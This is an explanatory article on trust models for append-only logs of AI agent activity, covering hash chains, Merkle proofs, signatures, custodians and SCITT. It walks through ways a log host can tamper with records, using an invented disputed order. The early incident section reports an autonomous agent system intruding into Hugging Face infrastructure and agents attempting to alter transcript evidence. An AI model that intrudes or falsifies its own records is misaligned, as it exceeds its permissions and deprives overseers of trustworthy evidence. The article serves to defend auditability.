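# Trust models for append-only records of AI agent activity

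## What is an append-only record of agent actions, and how could its keeper cheat?

An append-only record, or log, is a list whose keeper adds new entries at the end and leaves the old ones unchanged. Accountants have long worked this way, correcting a wrong entry by adding a new one. The practice now has a new use in recording the actions of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent calls other software ("tools"), sends messages, changes files, spends money and hands tasks to other agents. If somebody later disputes what it did, or whether anyone allowed it, the log may be the best evidence there is, but the company that holds the log is often a party to the dispute.

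There are four main ways to host such a log. One company can keep it alone. Several companies can keep it together, agreeing on every entry through a voting procedure called a consensus protocol. One host can keep it while outsiders, called witnesses, check that the host never rewrites published entries. Or the host can publish a short fingerprint of the log on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain and no single company controls. The four differ in cost and in who has to be honest for the record to be trustworthy, but they use the same few cryptographic tools and have to withstand the same tricks.

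### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 logged actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters. According to Zorz's *Halo-record* (2026), an article about an open-source logging tool, a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break. Hugging Face instead ran AI analysis agents over the log and had a timeline within hours, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

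It is less clear how complete that log was. The disclosure refers to "the full attacker action log", but Brian Kuan, the developer Zorz interviewed, says Hugging Face acknowledged in its own write-up that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Perhaps "full" means everything that survived. The attackers worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), which probably made the logs harder to recover.

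Hugging Face did not know at first whose models were involved. They were OpenAI's, running in internal cybersecurity evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* dates OpenAI's account to 21 July. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that outside investigators documented attempts by agents to alter transcript evidence. It concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on records inside an environment the agents can influence. The incident supports this conclusion well, but it is weaker evidence about dishonest hosts, because Hugging Face was the victim and had good reason to want an accurate log.

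Official guidance has moved in the same direction. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents makes auditability one of ten principles for managing their risks. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. But most agents write to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed existing approaches and found only two that gave their records any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection.

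### A disputed order

A small invented case makes the problem easier to follow. A buyer's purchasing agent orders parts for 40,000 euros from a seller's sales agent. The buyer's log of the deal has eight entries:

1. An employee of the buyer gives the agent the task of restocking a part.
2. The agent asks the seller's agent for a quote.
3. The seller's agent quotes 40,000 euros.
4. An automatic check finds the sum above the agent's own spending limit, so a human has to approve.
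5. The agent asks the purchasing manager for approval.
6. The manager approves.
7. The agent places the order.
8. The seller's agent confirms it.

Some weeks later the market price of the part collapses and the buyer refuses to pay. No human approved the order, the buyer's lawyers say; the agent acted on its own. The seller believes that the manager did approve, and asks to see entry 6. The log sits on the buyer's server. (Whether a missing approval would release the buyer from the contract is a legal question, and a separate one.)

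The case has four roles. The agent acts. The agent operator is the organisation that deploys and directs the agent, here the buyer. The log host stores and serves the log, and a verifier is anyone who checks a record later, such as the seller, an auditor, or a court. The buyer is also the log host here, which is why the seller is nervous. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, drew a similar division for logs in general. They assume an untrusted logger, clients who store events with it, and auditors who repeatedly challenge it. The logger must be able to prove that an individual event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions.

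The purchasing agent does much more than this one deal, and it produces 100,000 entries a day. Someone reading one entry a minute would need 69 days to read one day's output. So the seller cannot check the record by reading all of it, even if the buyer were willing to share its dealings with every other supplier.

### What an entry holds

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for agents, and its entry format is a fair example of what a thorough record contains. One field holds the tool call that the model proposed, with its parameters. A separate field holds the command that actually ran, because the two can differ. The entry also records the result, such as a return value, a database change or an error. Other fields cover the rules that software applied to the proposal and their results, the documents and earlier outputs the agent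 drew on, and the versions of the code involved. The approval field records who approved the action, what the screen showed them, and when they approved it. The delegation field identifies the agent that passed on the task and the limits of the authority it delegated. Each entry also has a sequence number and a time.

They leave the model's reasoning out on purpose. Reasoning traces vary between models and versions, they raise privacy and intellectual-property problems, and a model provider's contract may forbid logging them.

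A log can contain an entry for every action and still be useless in a dispute. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so an auditor knows that something happened but cannot reconstruct what. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many entries there are. Suppose entry 6 contains only the words "approval: yes". The seller might prove that the entry is genuine and still be unable to show who approved, or that the approval was for 40,000 euros.

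Responsibility can get lost the same way. In another of their examples, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. If the log names only the second agent, it shows the immediate caller but not who started the task.

The full content of a recorded action is called its payload. Payloads hold prices, customer data and other information a company will not share with outsiders, so Bindschaedler and colleagues store them separately from the log, with optional encryption. The log itself consists of short records, each containing basic metadata and a hash of the payload.

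### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. So a seller who holds only the hash of entry 6 can later ask the buyer for the entry, hash it and compare the two hashes. If they match, the seller has the same bytes that were originally hashed.

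A matching hash is useful but rather narrow evidence. According to Brömme, it is evidence that a file existed in this form when somebody committed to its hash and has not changed since, but not that the content is true, or that the person named in the file wrote it or had the authority to.

The check also fails if the same information is written differently. The prices 40000 and 40000.00 are equal but have unrelated hashes, so an honest buyer whose software reformats numbers would fail the check. Designers therefore fix one exact way to write each entry before hashing it. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a strict binary format because JSON, the usual text format for such data, doesn't fix the order of fields or the form of numbers.

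A digital signature ties a statement to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If the purchasing manager signs the approval with a personal key, the buyer's IT department cannot invent an approval without obtaining that key. The host's own signature protects much less against the host, because a buyer who wants a different entry 6 can write one and sign it. Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. This is a sensible ranking of techniques, but it omits who holds the signing key, which matters more than the technique in a dispute with the host.

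In a hash-chained record, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so entry 7 contains the hash of entry 6. If the buyer changes entry 6, the hash stored in entry 7 no longer matches. The buyer can correct entry 7, but must then correct entry 8 and every entry after it. A computer can redo a whole day's chain this way almost instantly. Zorz describes a vendor who deletes the entries from an embarrassing Tuesday and recomputes the hashes, leaving the file consistent. The deletion can be detected only if somebody else had already recorded one of the later hashes and kept it out of the vendor's reach.

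### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To prove that entry 6 is in a hash chain, the buyer has to produce every record between it and the hash that the seller noted at the end of the day. With a Merkle tree, the buyer can prove the same thing using only a few hashes.

Hashing each of the eight entries gives h1 to h8. Joining neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashing each pair gives h12 (from h1 and h2), h34, h56 and h78. Repeating this step gives h1234 and h5678, and repeating it once more gives a single hash, the Merkle root, which depends on every byte of all eight entries.

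Now suppose the seller has the root and wants to check entry 6. The buyer hands over the entry and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The seller then does the following:

1. Hash entry 6, which gives h6.
2. Hash h5 and h6 together, which gives h56.
3. Hash h56 and h78 together, which gives h5678.
4. Hash h1234 and h5678 together, and compare the outcome with the root.

Those three hashes are the inclusion proof. They take up 96 bytes, and the seller does not see the other seven entries. To pass off a false entry 6, the buyer would have to find a different input somewhere along the path that gives the same hash, which nobody knows how to do.

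The number of hashes in a proof equals the number of rounds of pairing needed to reach a single hash. For eight entries that is 3, because 2³ = 8. For 100,000 entries it is 17, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536 and 2¹⁷ is 131,072. So the buyer can prove one entry out of a full day's output with 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) credits Crosby and Wallach with showing that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

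All this also takes little computing. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their complete system at a median of about 48 microseconds per entry, with each entry taking up 512 bytes. For the purchasing agent, that is roughly five seconds of computing and 51 megabytes a day. It is harder to get the root to the seller, or to someone the seller trusts, before the buyer has a reason to change it. Hosts usually publish the root in a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root at one moment. A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that a later checkpoint extends an earlier one without changing it.

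### What a dishonest host can do

A host that wants to cheat has eight basic moves. The table applies them to the order.

| The host | In the log of the order | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| edits an entry | Entry 6 now approves 4,000 euros | Integrity |
| deletes an entry | Entry 6 is gone and the later entries have new numbers | Integrity |
| cuts off the end | The log stops at entry 5, a request that nobody answered | Integrity |
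| equivocates | The seller saw entry 6 before shipping; the court gets a log without it | Integrity |
| reorders entries | Entries 6 and 7 swap places, so the approval follows the order | Ordering |
| backdates an entry | The manager approved on Tuesday, after Monday's order, and the entry bears Monday's date | Ordering |
| withholds an entry | The host serves seven entries and cannot find the sixth | Availability |
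| refuses an entry | The approval arrives and the host never writes it down | Availability |

Integrity means every entry the log accepted is still there, unchanged, and the same for everyone who looks. Ordering means the sequence and times are right. Availability means people can read entries from the log and add new ones. The boundaries between these categories are a little arbitrary. For example, cutting off the end of a log violates integrity because the host falsely presents the shortened log as complete, though the missing entries could also look like an availability problem.

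Most of these methods help a buyer escape the contract, but backdating helps a buyer whose agent actually did order without permission and who now has to satisfy an auditor.

Crude edits are the easiest to catch. Removing entries from the end is harder to catch, because the first five entries of an unaltered chain still form a valid chain and pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting the removal requires someone who holds one of the removed entries. The seller has a copy of the confirmation it sent, but that is a message, not a log entry, so the buyer can say that its log never contained it.

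Equivocation, or showing different versions of the log to different verifiers, is worse still because both versions can have perfect chains and valid signatures. The seller and the court each see nothing wrong with the log, and they find out only if they compare their copies.

The host can backdate an entry because it writes the timestamp itself. A hash held by an outside party gives firmer evidence of the date, but Brömme points out that it proves only that the entry existed by the time the hash was committed, not when the event took place. That may be enough for the auditor. If the seller received a root on Monday evening and the buyer cannot produce an inclusion proof connecting the approval to that root, the approval was not in Monday's log.

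Entries can also be out of order without anyone cheating. Agents often do several things at once, and the log lists them in the order in which they reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the recorder tag entries for concurrent actions, so that a verifier does not infer from their order that one caused another.

A host can also withhold entries without being caught by inclusion proofs. An inclusion proof shows whether a given entry is in the log, but not whether the host has returned every entry that matches a request. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a host that returns ten records when twenty exist, and each of the ten passes every check. The seller knows that an approval should exist and can ask for it, but an auditor who requests "all orders above the limit" doesn't know which records to expect.

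The log contains no trace of a refused entry or of an omission, which is an action that nobody submitted to it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a signed log of three emails passes verification even though the mail gateway shows a fourth.

### The exposure window

Detecting a rewrite requires a hash that the host can no longer change because the seller, a witness or a blockchain already has it. Until one of them has the hash, the buyer can alter entry 6, rebuild the tree and publish the new root as if it were the first. The exposure window is the time between an action and the first commitment to its record that the log host cannot alter. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar measure, the "compromise window", which runs from the last published commitment to the moment an attacker might take over the machine. They write that more frequent commitments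 narrow this window but do not eliminate it.

Suppose the manager approves at 14:02 and the buyer publishes a root every hour, on the hour. The buyer then has 58 minutes to rewrite entry 6 before the next root. At 100,000 entries a day, an hourly root leaves up to about 4,200 entries open to rewriting at any moment, and a daily root leaves up to 100,000. Publishing a root every 100 entries would cut the time for rewriting to about 86 seconds at most, plus however long publication takes.

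A short window does not help against a host that lies from the start. Crosby and Wallach promise only that events logged before the host turns dishonest stay tamper-evident, and they add that nobody knows when that happens. They call this change a Byzantine failure, meaning that a participant may behave in any way, including lying, rather than just stop working. A buyer who planned to disown the order could record a refusal in entry 6 and commit to it on time. If the seller held the manager's signature on the approval, it would protect against this better than any tree.

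All of this makes a log tamper-evident, which means the seller can tell afterwards that something changed. The log is still not tamper-proof, because the buyer owns the disk and can overwrite it or throw it away. The seller also cannot recover the old entry from the root, because the root's 32 bytes do not contain it. If the buyer's entry 6 fails the check, it is not the entry the buyer committed to in July, but what the manager really approved stays unknown unless somebody kept a copy.

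## What does a log prove when the company running the agent also keeps it?

In the simplest arrangement, the buyer runs the purchasing agent, owns the disk that holds the log, and controls every signing key and administrator password. Nobody outside the company sees the log until a dispute starts. This arrangement costs very little and, with some additions, can catch an intruder or a dishonest employee. It offers almost no protection against the buyer itself because of how a hash chain works.

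### Building the chain

Entry 1 has no predecessor, so its field for the previous hash stays empty or holds zeros. The buyer's software hashes the whole of entry 1, including that field, copies the result into entry 2, and carries on in the same way up to entry 8. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for agents, writes the rule as a formula:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

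JCS is a standard that fixes the exact form of JSON data before hashing, and "hex" writes the hash as 64 characters.

The seller checks the log by hashing each entry and comparing the result with the hash stored in the next one. A log of eight entries takes seven comparisons. No entry contains the hash of entry 8 yet, so until entry 9 is added, the buyer can change entry 8 without causing a mismatch.

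### Rewriting from entry 6

Suppose the buyer changes the approved sum in entry 6 from 40,000 to 4,000 euros. The table shows how this affects the chain, using invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Original: hash it contains | Original: its own hash | Rewritten: hash it contains | Rewritten: its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | e630 | 91c4 | e630 | 91c4 |
| 6 | 91c4 | 3fa0 | 91c4 | d27b |
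| 7 | 3fa0 | b815 | d27b | 06ee |
| 8 | b815 | 7d42 | 06ee | c93f |

The buyer has to compute three new hashes and correct two fields. All seven comparisons then succeed again, and nothing in the file shows that the chain was rewritten.

The seller can expose the change only with an old hash from entry 6 or later (3fa0, b815 or 7d42). The hash of entry 5, 91c4, is the same in both versions, so it can't reveal the change on its own. If the seller holds only 7d42, it knows that something in the eight entries changed, but not what. If it also holds 91c4, it can narrow the change down to entries 6 to 8. The buyer could accuse the seller of inventing the old hash, so the seller also needs to show where it came from. The buyer's signature on the hash would prove this.

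### Cutting off the end

The buyer could instead delete entries 6, 7 and 8. This takes even less work, because the buyer has nothing to recompute. Each entry refers only to the one before it, so entry 5 contains no sign that entry 6 ever existed, and the remaining five entries pass all four comparisons.

An old hash from entry 6 or later also exposes this, as does a reliable count of the entries. Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record that contains the number of records and a hash computed from all their hashes. A crashed agent leaves no closing record, so Sharif calls its session "orphaned" and has monitoring software add one marked as a failure. A buyer that cuts the log after entry 5 can therefore blame a crash, or write a new closing record with a smaller count.

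*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, keeps the chain's length and latest hash in a separate file on the same machine. This catches someone who shortens the log but doesn't update the other file. Anyone who controls the machine can change both files, so the paper fairly describes the separate file as an aid on the same host and not a remote trust anchor.

### Who can get round each control

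Companies commonly add one of four controls to a chain. The protection each control provides depends mostly on who has the keys and who administers the machines.

| Control | Who holds the keys | Who has administrator rights | Against an outside intruder | Against the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed entries | The buyer | The buyer | Works until the intruder can use the key | Nothing |
| A new key for every entry | The logging machine has the current key, a trusted machine the first | The buyer, often on both machines | Protects entries written before the break-in | Nothing if the buyer has kept the first key |
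| Write-once storage | Nobody; it needs no key | The buyer | Stops overwriting | Little, if the buyer can replace the storage |
| CloudTrail digests | Amazon | The buyer, for its own storage and settings | Exposes edits and deletions | The same, but only for calls to Amazon's services |

**Signatures.** An intruder who can write to the log but cannot use the signing key cannot produce a valid new entry 6. The seller must already know the buyer's public key, or the intruder could make a new key pair and re-sign the whole log. The buyer, however, has the signing key, and Sahu (2026) writes in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that whoever has the key can edit the history and re-sign it from any point forward. Sharif writes that signatures prevent even the system storing the log from changing records undetected. That holds only if the storage system cannot use the signing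 key, and here the buyer controls both.

**Keys that change.** An intruder who takes over the logging machine usually finds the key on it. In the 1990s Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked out how to make that key useless for forging older entries. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe the method, and a journal version followed as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). At the start, the logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it then does the following:

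1. Compute the entry's chain hash.
2. Use the current key to compute a tag on that hash. The tag is a message authentication code, which works like a signature except that checking it takes the same secret key as making it.
3. Hash the current key to get the next one.
4. Erase the current key.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 8 finds only the key for entry 9. To forge entry 6, the intruder would need the sixth key, which would mean running the hash function backwards. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute all the later ones and check every tag. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity. It ends at the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the compromised machine writes. Schneier and Kelsey imagine an intruder who logs a fake attack hours after the real one.

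Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found two gaps in the scheme. One is that an intruder can cut entries off the end while the log is open, unless the trusted machine knows how many to expect. The intruder cannot replace the first missing entry, because its key has been erased, so no valid entries can follow the cut. Schneier and Kelsey's remedy is for the machine to close the log with a final record and then erase its last key, but an agent that runs all year may rarely close its log.

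The other gap arises when an auditor asks the trusted machine to check only the latest hash and tag, as the original procedure allows. Suppose the intruder breaks in just before entry 8, changes entry 6, and recomputes the chain hashes but leaves the old tags on entries 6 and 7. Entry 8 then gets a correct tag with the key the intruder found, so the check passes. The trusted machine finds the bad tags only when it gets the full log and checks every tag.

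Ma and Tsudik fold all the signatures into one and erase the separate ones, so that nobody can remove an entry's contribution afterwards. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) also uses one running tag, but saves encrypted copies of it from time to time. An auditor can then see roughly where the tampering began, and an intruder who shortens the log cannot restore an old tag.

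None of this stops the buyer from rewriting the log, because it owns the logging machine from the first entry and can save the first key instead of erasing it. If it also runs the trusted machine, it has that key anyway. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a 2006 email in which Kelsey makes the same point, that such logs work only if the machine can be trusted when it writes them. For machines in less trusted hands, Schneier and Kelsey suggest adding tamper-resistant hardware and regular inspections.

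Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion requires a medium nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Newer systems make the program wait until each entry has been sent to special hardware. Zhao and colleagues note that this wait slows busy machines and that the hardware is impractical in ordinary cloud environments.

An intruder working over the network cannot physically replace a disk, but the buyer can write the altered chain to a new disk and throw the old one away. Sharif therefore suggests that someone other than the agent operator, "a compliance team or third-party auditor", keep a second, append-only copy, with hourly or daily comparisons. The buyer's compliance team may well stop a rogue administrator, but it is part of the buyer, so it doesn't give the seller the independent check that a third-party auditor could.

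**Signed digests.** Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs CloudTrail, which logs calls to AWS in a customer's account. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail hashes each log file it delivers, lists each hour's hashes in a digest file, and signs the digest with its own private key. The log files and digests go into the customer's own storage, so the customer's administrators can delete them but can't forge replacements without that key.

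Each digest includes the signature of the previous one, so a missing digest breaks the chain. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that CloudTrail also delivers an empty digest for an hour without activity. Because a digest is due every hour, a log with its end removed has too few of them.

The customer can still switch the feature off. In AWS's example, a customer disables it at noon on 2 January and restarts it at noon on 10 January, and AWS creates no digests for the log files from those eight days. AWS's checking tool ignores log files that aren't listed in a digest. Anyone who looks for the gap can see it, but misconfigured storage or a service disruption can also leave digests missing.

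CloudTrail's narrow coverage matters more for the order. If the manager approves the order in the buyer's purchasing software, CloudTrail may show that a program called an AWS service at 14:02, but that does not prove the manager approved 40,000 euros. If the buyer built its own digest system and signed the digests with its own key, they would prove no more than ordinary signatures do.

### Log formats for agents

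Several developers have published chained log formats for agents, and most acknowledge the formats' limits. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The August 2026 version requires twelve fields, including the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and the previous hash, but signatures are optional.

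One of the new fields indicates whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. For AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires the software to record the authorisation before any payment. This is useful because a log written afterwards cannot show that any check took place beforehand. But the buyer's software fills in the field, and although a false value violates the draft, nothing in the chain would reveal it.

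Sharif accepts that an agent's record of its own actions is weaker evidence, because the agent could omit or change entries. For the top three of its five trust levels, the draft recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write and sign the records. The draft says such a component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is true of the software, but the gateway is not necessarily independent of the company running the agent. The buyer may own the gateway too, and has a 40,000-euro incentive to omit or alter records.

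The draft presents itself as a response to the AI Act's logging duty, which it dates to August 2026. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* reports that the high-risk obligations have since moved to 2 December 2027. Even then, a company could probably comply with a plain log. The Act requires automatic recording, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic tamper-evidence.

Halo-record, Kuan's open-source tool, uses no secret key, so anyone can check a log without asking the vendor. But anyone who can write to the file, including an intruder, can also rebuild the chain. In the documentation, Kuan advertises an audit trail "the vendor runs but cannot edit". He later concedes that the operator can delete a day of records and re-seal the chain, but he calls this a failure of completeness and says the chain still proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. This seems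 too generous, because an operator who can re-seal the chain after a deletion can also do so after an edit, as the table for entry 6 shows. Kuan's remedy for missing records is to leave a copy of the count and latest hash with an outside party, which would also expose edits.

Sahu's format requires a signature on every record and hashes the previous line exactly as stored, so programs that write numbers differently can still verify the same chain. Sahu admits that the format cannot detect records missing from the end of the log, unrecorded actions or false timestamps, but chose not to require an outside service because some of the intended users work offline.

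The documentation for *arcaeon-ledger*, a small logging package, lists "non-proofs" before features. The package's basic claim is only that "this file was not rewritten in place", and the list notes that someone who rebuilds the chain from the start also rebuilds the stated authorship. The package can send its latest hash to an outside party. According to the documentation, security depends on the longest gap between these copies, not the average gap. A buyer that sends a hash every minute but skips one afternoon can still edit the log during that afternoon.

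### What it costs

A self-kept chain takes very little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured 22 microseconds per chained event on a single processor core, or about 44,600 events a second. Adding the same events to a plain list in memory took 0.24 microseconds each, so the chain is 93 times slower, but it would still need little more than two seconds for the purchasing agent's 100,000 daily entries. *CascadeLedger* (2026) reports a median of 0.41 milliseconds for hashing all the records of one request, which has about four events.

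Signing a record takes about 102 microseconds, compared with under 15 for a chain update, according to *Authenticated Workflows* (2026). Sharif estimates roughly 2 milliseconds per signed record, perhaps because of slower software or hardware. Even at that rate, signing a day's 100,000 entries takes 200 seconds. *Authenticated Workflows* reports that each call to a language model or a remote service takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so nobody would notice the delay from signing. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that content scanning and model-based checks cause most of the delay, and logging very little.

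Based on Sharif's storage estimates, the purchasing agent would produce 100 to 200 megabytes of records a day, or at most 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Having an outside timestamp service certify each record would add 50 to 200 milliseconds, or 1.4 to 5.6 hours of waiting a day for 100,000 records, which is why Sharif recommends certifying them in batches.

Tamper-evident logging performs worse when the software records everything a computer's operating system does. Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier tamper-evident logger, QuickLog2, on seven heavy workloads, and it lost between 31% and 98% of the log data. Its processor overhead ranged from 16% to 895% across their experiments. Their own system, Nitro, lost at most 2.2% on the same workloads. The purchasing agent averages little more than one entry a second, far below these loads. But a company that also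 logs system calls, to see what its agent's tools really did, should test for lost data, because the chain still passes every check if the logger drops an entry before adding it.

### When a self-kept log is enough

Few designs work better for debugging. The engineer who reads the log wants to know why the agent ordered the wrong part and has no reason to deceive herself. The agent also keeps working when an outside service is down, and outsiders don't even learn how many orders it places.

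A self-kept log can also work well against intruders, because the company and its investigators then want the same thing, as they did at Hugging Face in July. An unkeyed chain on the same disk isn't enough, but a chain with changing keys is, as long as the trusted machine receives the log often and the intruder can't reach it. Splitting rights within the company also helps against employees. If only the security team holds the first key, the purchasing department's administrator can't quietly rewrite an approval.

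The seller is in a worse position, though the log may still be useful to it. If the buyer produces a log in which entry 6 approves 40,000 euros, the seller can rely on that entry, because the buyer had good reason to remove it and did not. The seller learns almost nothing from a log without the approval, since the buyer could have removed it.

The two companies could improve on this without involving anyone else. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that send each other their latest chain hashes and log the exchange. The purchasing agent could similarly include the hash of entry 6 in the signed order, which would add 32 bytes. If the buyer later altered the approval, the seller would have the buyer's signature on the old hash. This protects only the entries before the exchange, and only for a party that dealt with the agent and kept the message. An auditor who arrives a year later would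 have to get the hash from such a party.

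## What changes when an independent company keeps the log?

Suppose the buyer hires another company, a custodian, to keep its purchasing agent's log. The buyer still writes and signs the entries, but it sends each one to the custodian and can't take it back. An auditor who arrives a year later can get the log from the custodian instead of having to find someone who dealt with the agent and kept the messages.

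Having an independent company keep the log protects the seller fairly well against a buyer acting alone, but much less against a buyer and a log keeper who cooperate. Such cooperation is a risk because the buyer pays the log keeper.

### How SCITT divides the work

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a general design for such services, usually called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the document in 2026 as a proposed standard, RFC 9943. The designers had software suppliers in mind, who sign statements about their products, such as security test results, that customers may want to check much later. The table applies the SCITT terms to the order.

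| SCITT term | Meaning | In the order |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Whoever makes and signs a statement | The buyer |
| Signed statement | The statement with the issuer's signature | An entry, such as the approval |
| Transparency service | Whoever keeps the log | The custodian |
| Registration policy | The checks a statement must pass to enter the log | The custodian's rules for the buyer's entries |
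| Receipt | The service's signed proof that the log contains the statement | The custodian's proof for entry 6 |
| Relying party | Anyone who uses or checks a statement | The seller, an auditor or a court |

To register entry 6, the custodian authenticates the sender and checks the buyer's signature. It then applies its registration policy, adds the entry to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt may come later, but never before the entry is in the log. It contains an inclusion proof, so the seller can check it offline with the custodian's public key. (The standard's own example of a receipt comes from a log of eight statements and contains three hashes, as many as the proof for entry 6 needs.)

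The buyer can sign a hash of a long or confidential payload instead of the payload itself, so the custodian doesn't need to see the prices. The custodian has to put its own registration policy in the log, so an auditor can later find out what the custodian checked when it accepted entry 6. The custodian does not check whether the manager approved. Birkholz and colleagues write that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement.

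### What the standard leaves open

Birkholz and colleagues require the log's data structure to be append-only, which means that nobody can change, delete or reorder the registered statements. They also require "non-equivocation", which means that the log has no fork. Everyone with access sees the same statements in the same order, and can check that this sequence matches any receipts they have verified.

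The standard doesn't prescribe a single way to do this. Birkholz and colleagues mention trusted hardware, consensus protocols and cryptographic evidence as possible protections, and they leave the security review of any particular data structure out of scope. A service's receipts have to support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. So two custodians can both call themselves SCITT services even if one runs a single server and the other runs a group of machines that check each other. The seller can't tell from a receipt how well the custodian protects the log.

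They also write that any auditor with read access can easily pinpoint an inconsistency. This is true if the auditor holds a receipt that doesn't match the log, but not if the custodian gives auditors different versions of the log, each internally consistent.

A relying party also can't assume that the log lists statements in the order the issuer made them, unless the custodian's policy promises this. This could matter a lot for the buyer's defence, since an approval given after the order was placed is worth much less than one given before.

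### A version for AI agents

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) fills in several of these gaps for AI agents. Pinar Emirdag works for VERIDIC, a company with its own infrastructure for keeping such records. Like Sharif's log format, the profile is one person's Internet-Draft, not a standard, and the April version was due to expire on 15 October 2026. In this design, the agent operator is the issuer, and an independent "Evidence Custodian" runs the transparency service.

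Emirdag requires a record for every "material" action an agent takes, such as moving money, making a contract or opening regulated data. Entry 7, the order, clearly qualifies. Entry 6, the approval, probably doesn't, because a human gave it and the definition covers actions by the agent. The order's record can include a link to a signed statement of what the agent's principal intended, but this is optional. A seller who plans to rely on such a log should insist that the approval get its own record.

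The buyer's software computes two hashes for each record. The content hash is the hash of the payload, and the chain hash ties the record to the one before it. For entry 6 the chain hash is:

chain6 = SHA-256(content6 || chain5 || time6 || ID)

The double bars mean that the software joins the pieces end to end. The pieces are the content hash of the approval (32 bytes), the chain hash of entry 5 (32 bytes), the time of the action in milliseconds (8 bytes), the length of the agent's ID (4 bytes) and the ID itself. If the ID is "purchasing-agent-1", which has 18 characters, the input is 94 bytes long.

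All these pieces sit in a header outside the payload, so an outsider can check the chain without reading what the agent did. The header also contains a sequence number, which is covered by the buyer's signature but isn't part of the chain hash. Numbering starts at zero, so the sixth entry is number 5.

The custodian must reject a record with the wrong format, an unknown or invalid signature, the wrong previous hash or the wrong number. Otherwise, it adds the record and signs a receipt with the record's ID, chain hash, number and time of admission. The time of admission improves on a self-kept log because it comes from a clock the buyer doesn't control.

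### The 300-second limit

The custodian must also reject a record if more than 300 seconds have passed between its capture and its submission. At 100,000 entries a day, up to about 350 entries could be waiting at any moment, and the buyer can still rewrite them until it submits them. If the manager approves at 14:02, the buyer should be able to rewrite the record of that approval only until about 14:07.

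This limit works only for an honest buyer, because the buyer's own software writes the capture time. A buyer who wants another hour to think about entry 6 can hold it back and give it a fresh capture time. The gap between the action and its capture also has no limit. A buyer could submit an approval on Tuesday and say that the manager gave it on Monday, and the record would pass. But the receipt would show that the approval arrived on Tuesday, and its number would be higher than the order's, so an auditor who reads the receipt would not be fooled.

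It is hard for the buyer to withhold a busy agent's record for long. Each record contains the chain hash of the one before it, so while the buyer withholds entry 6, it can't submit any later records from the same agent. If the agent normally sends more than one record a second, a three-week gap will look suspicious to a custodian that watches for gaps, but Emirdag doesn't require the custodian to watch for them.

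The limit may cause more trouble for honest companies. If the connection to the custodian fails for ten minutes, the oldest waiting records become too old to submit, and the later ones can't be submitted without them. The buyer would then have to rebuild and re-sign that stretch of the chain with new capture times, which is what a dishonest buyer would do.

### Who assigns the numbers

Each agent ID has one chain, and the software can't finish a record until the one before it is complete. If the agent does several things at once, the records queue and enter the chain in the order they arrive. Emirdag allows two ways of numbering these records.

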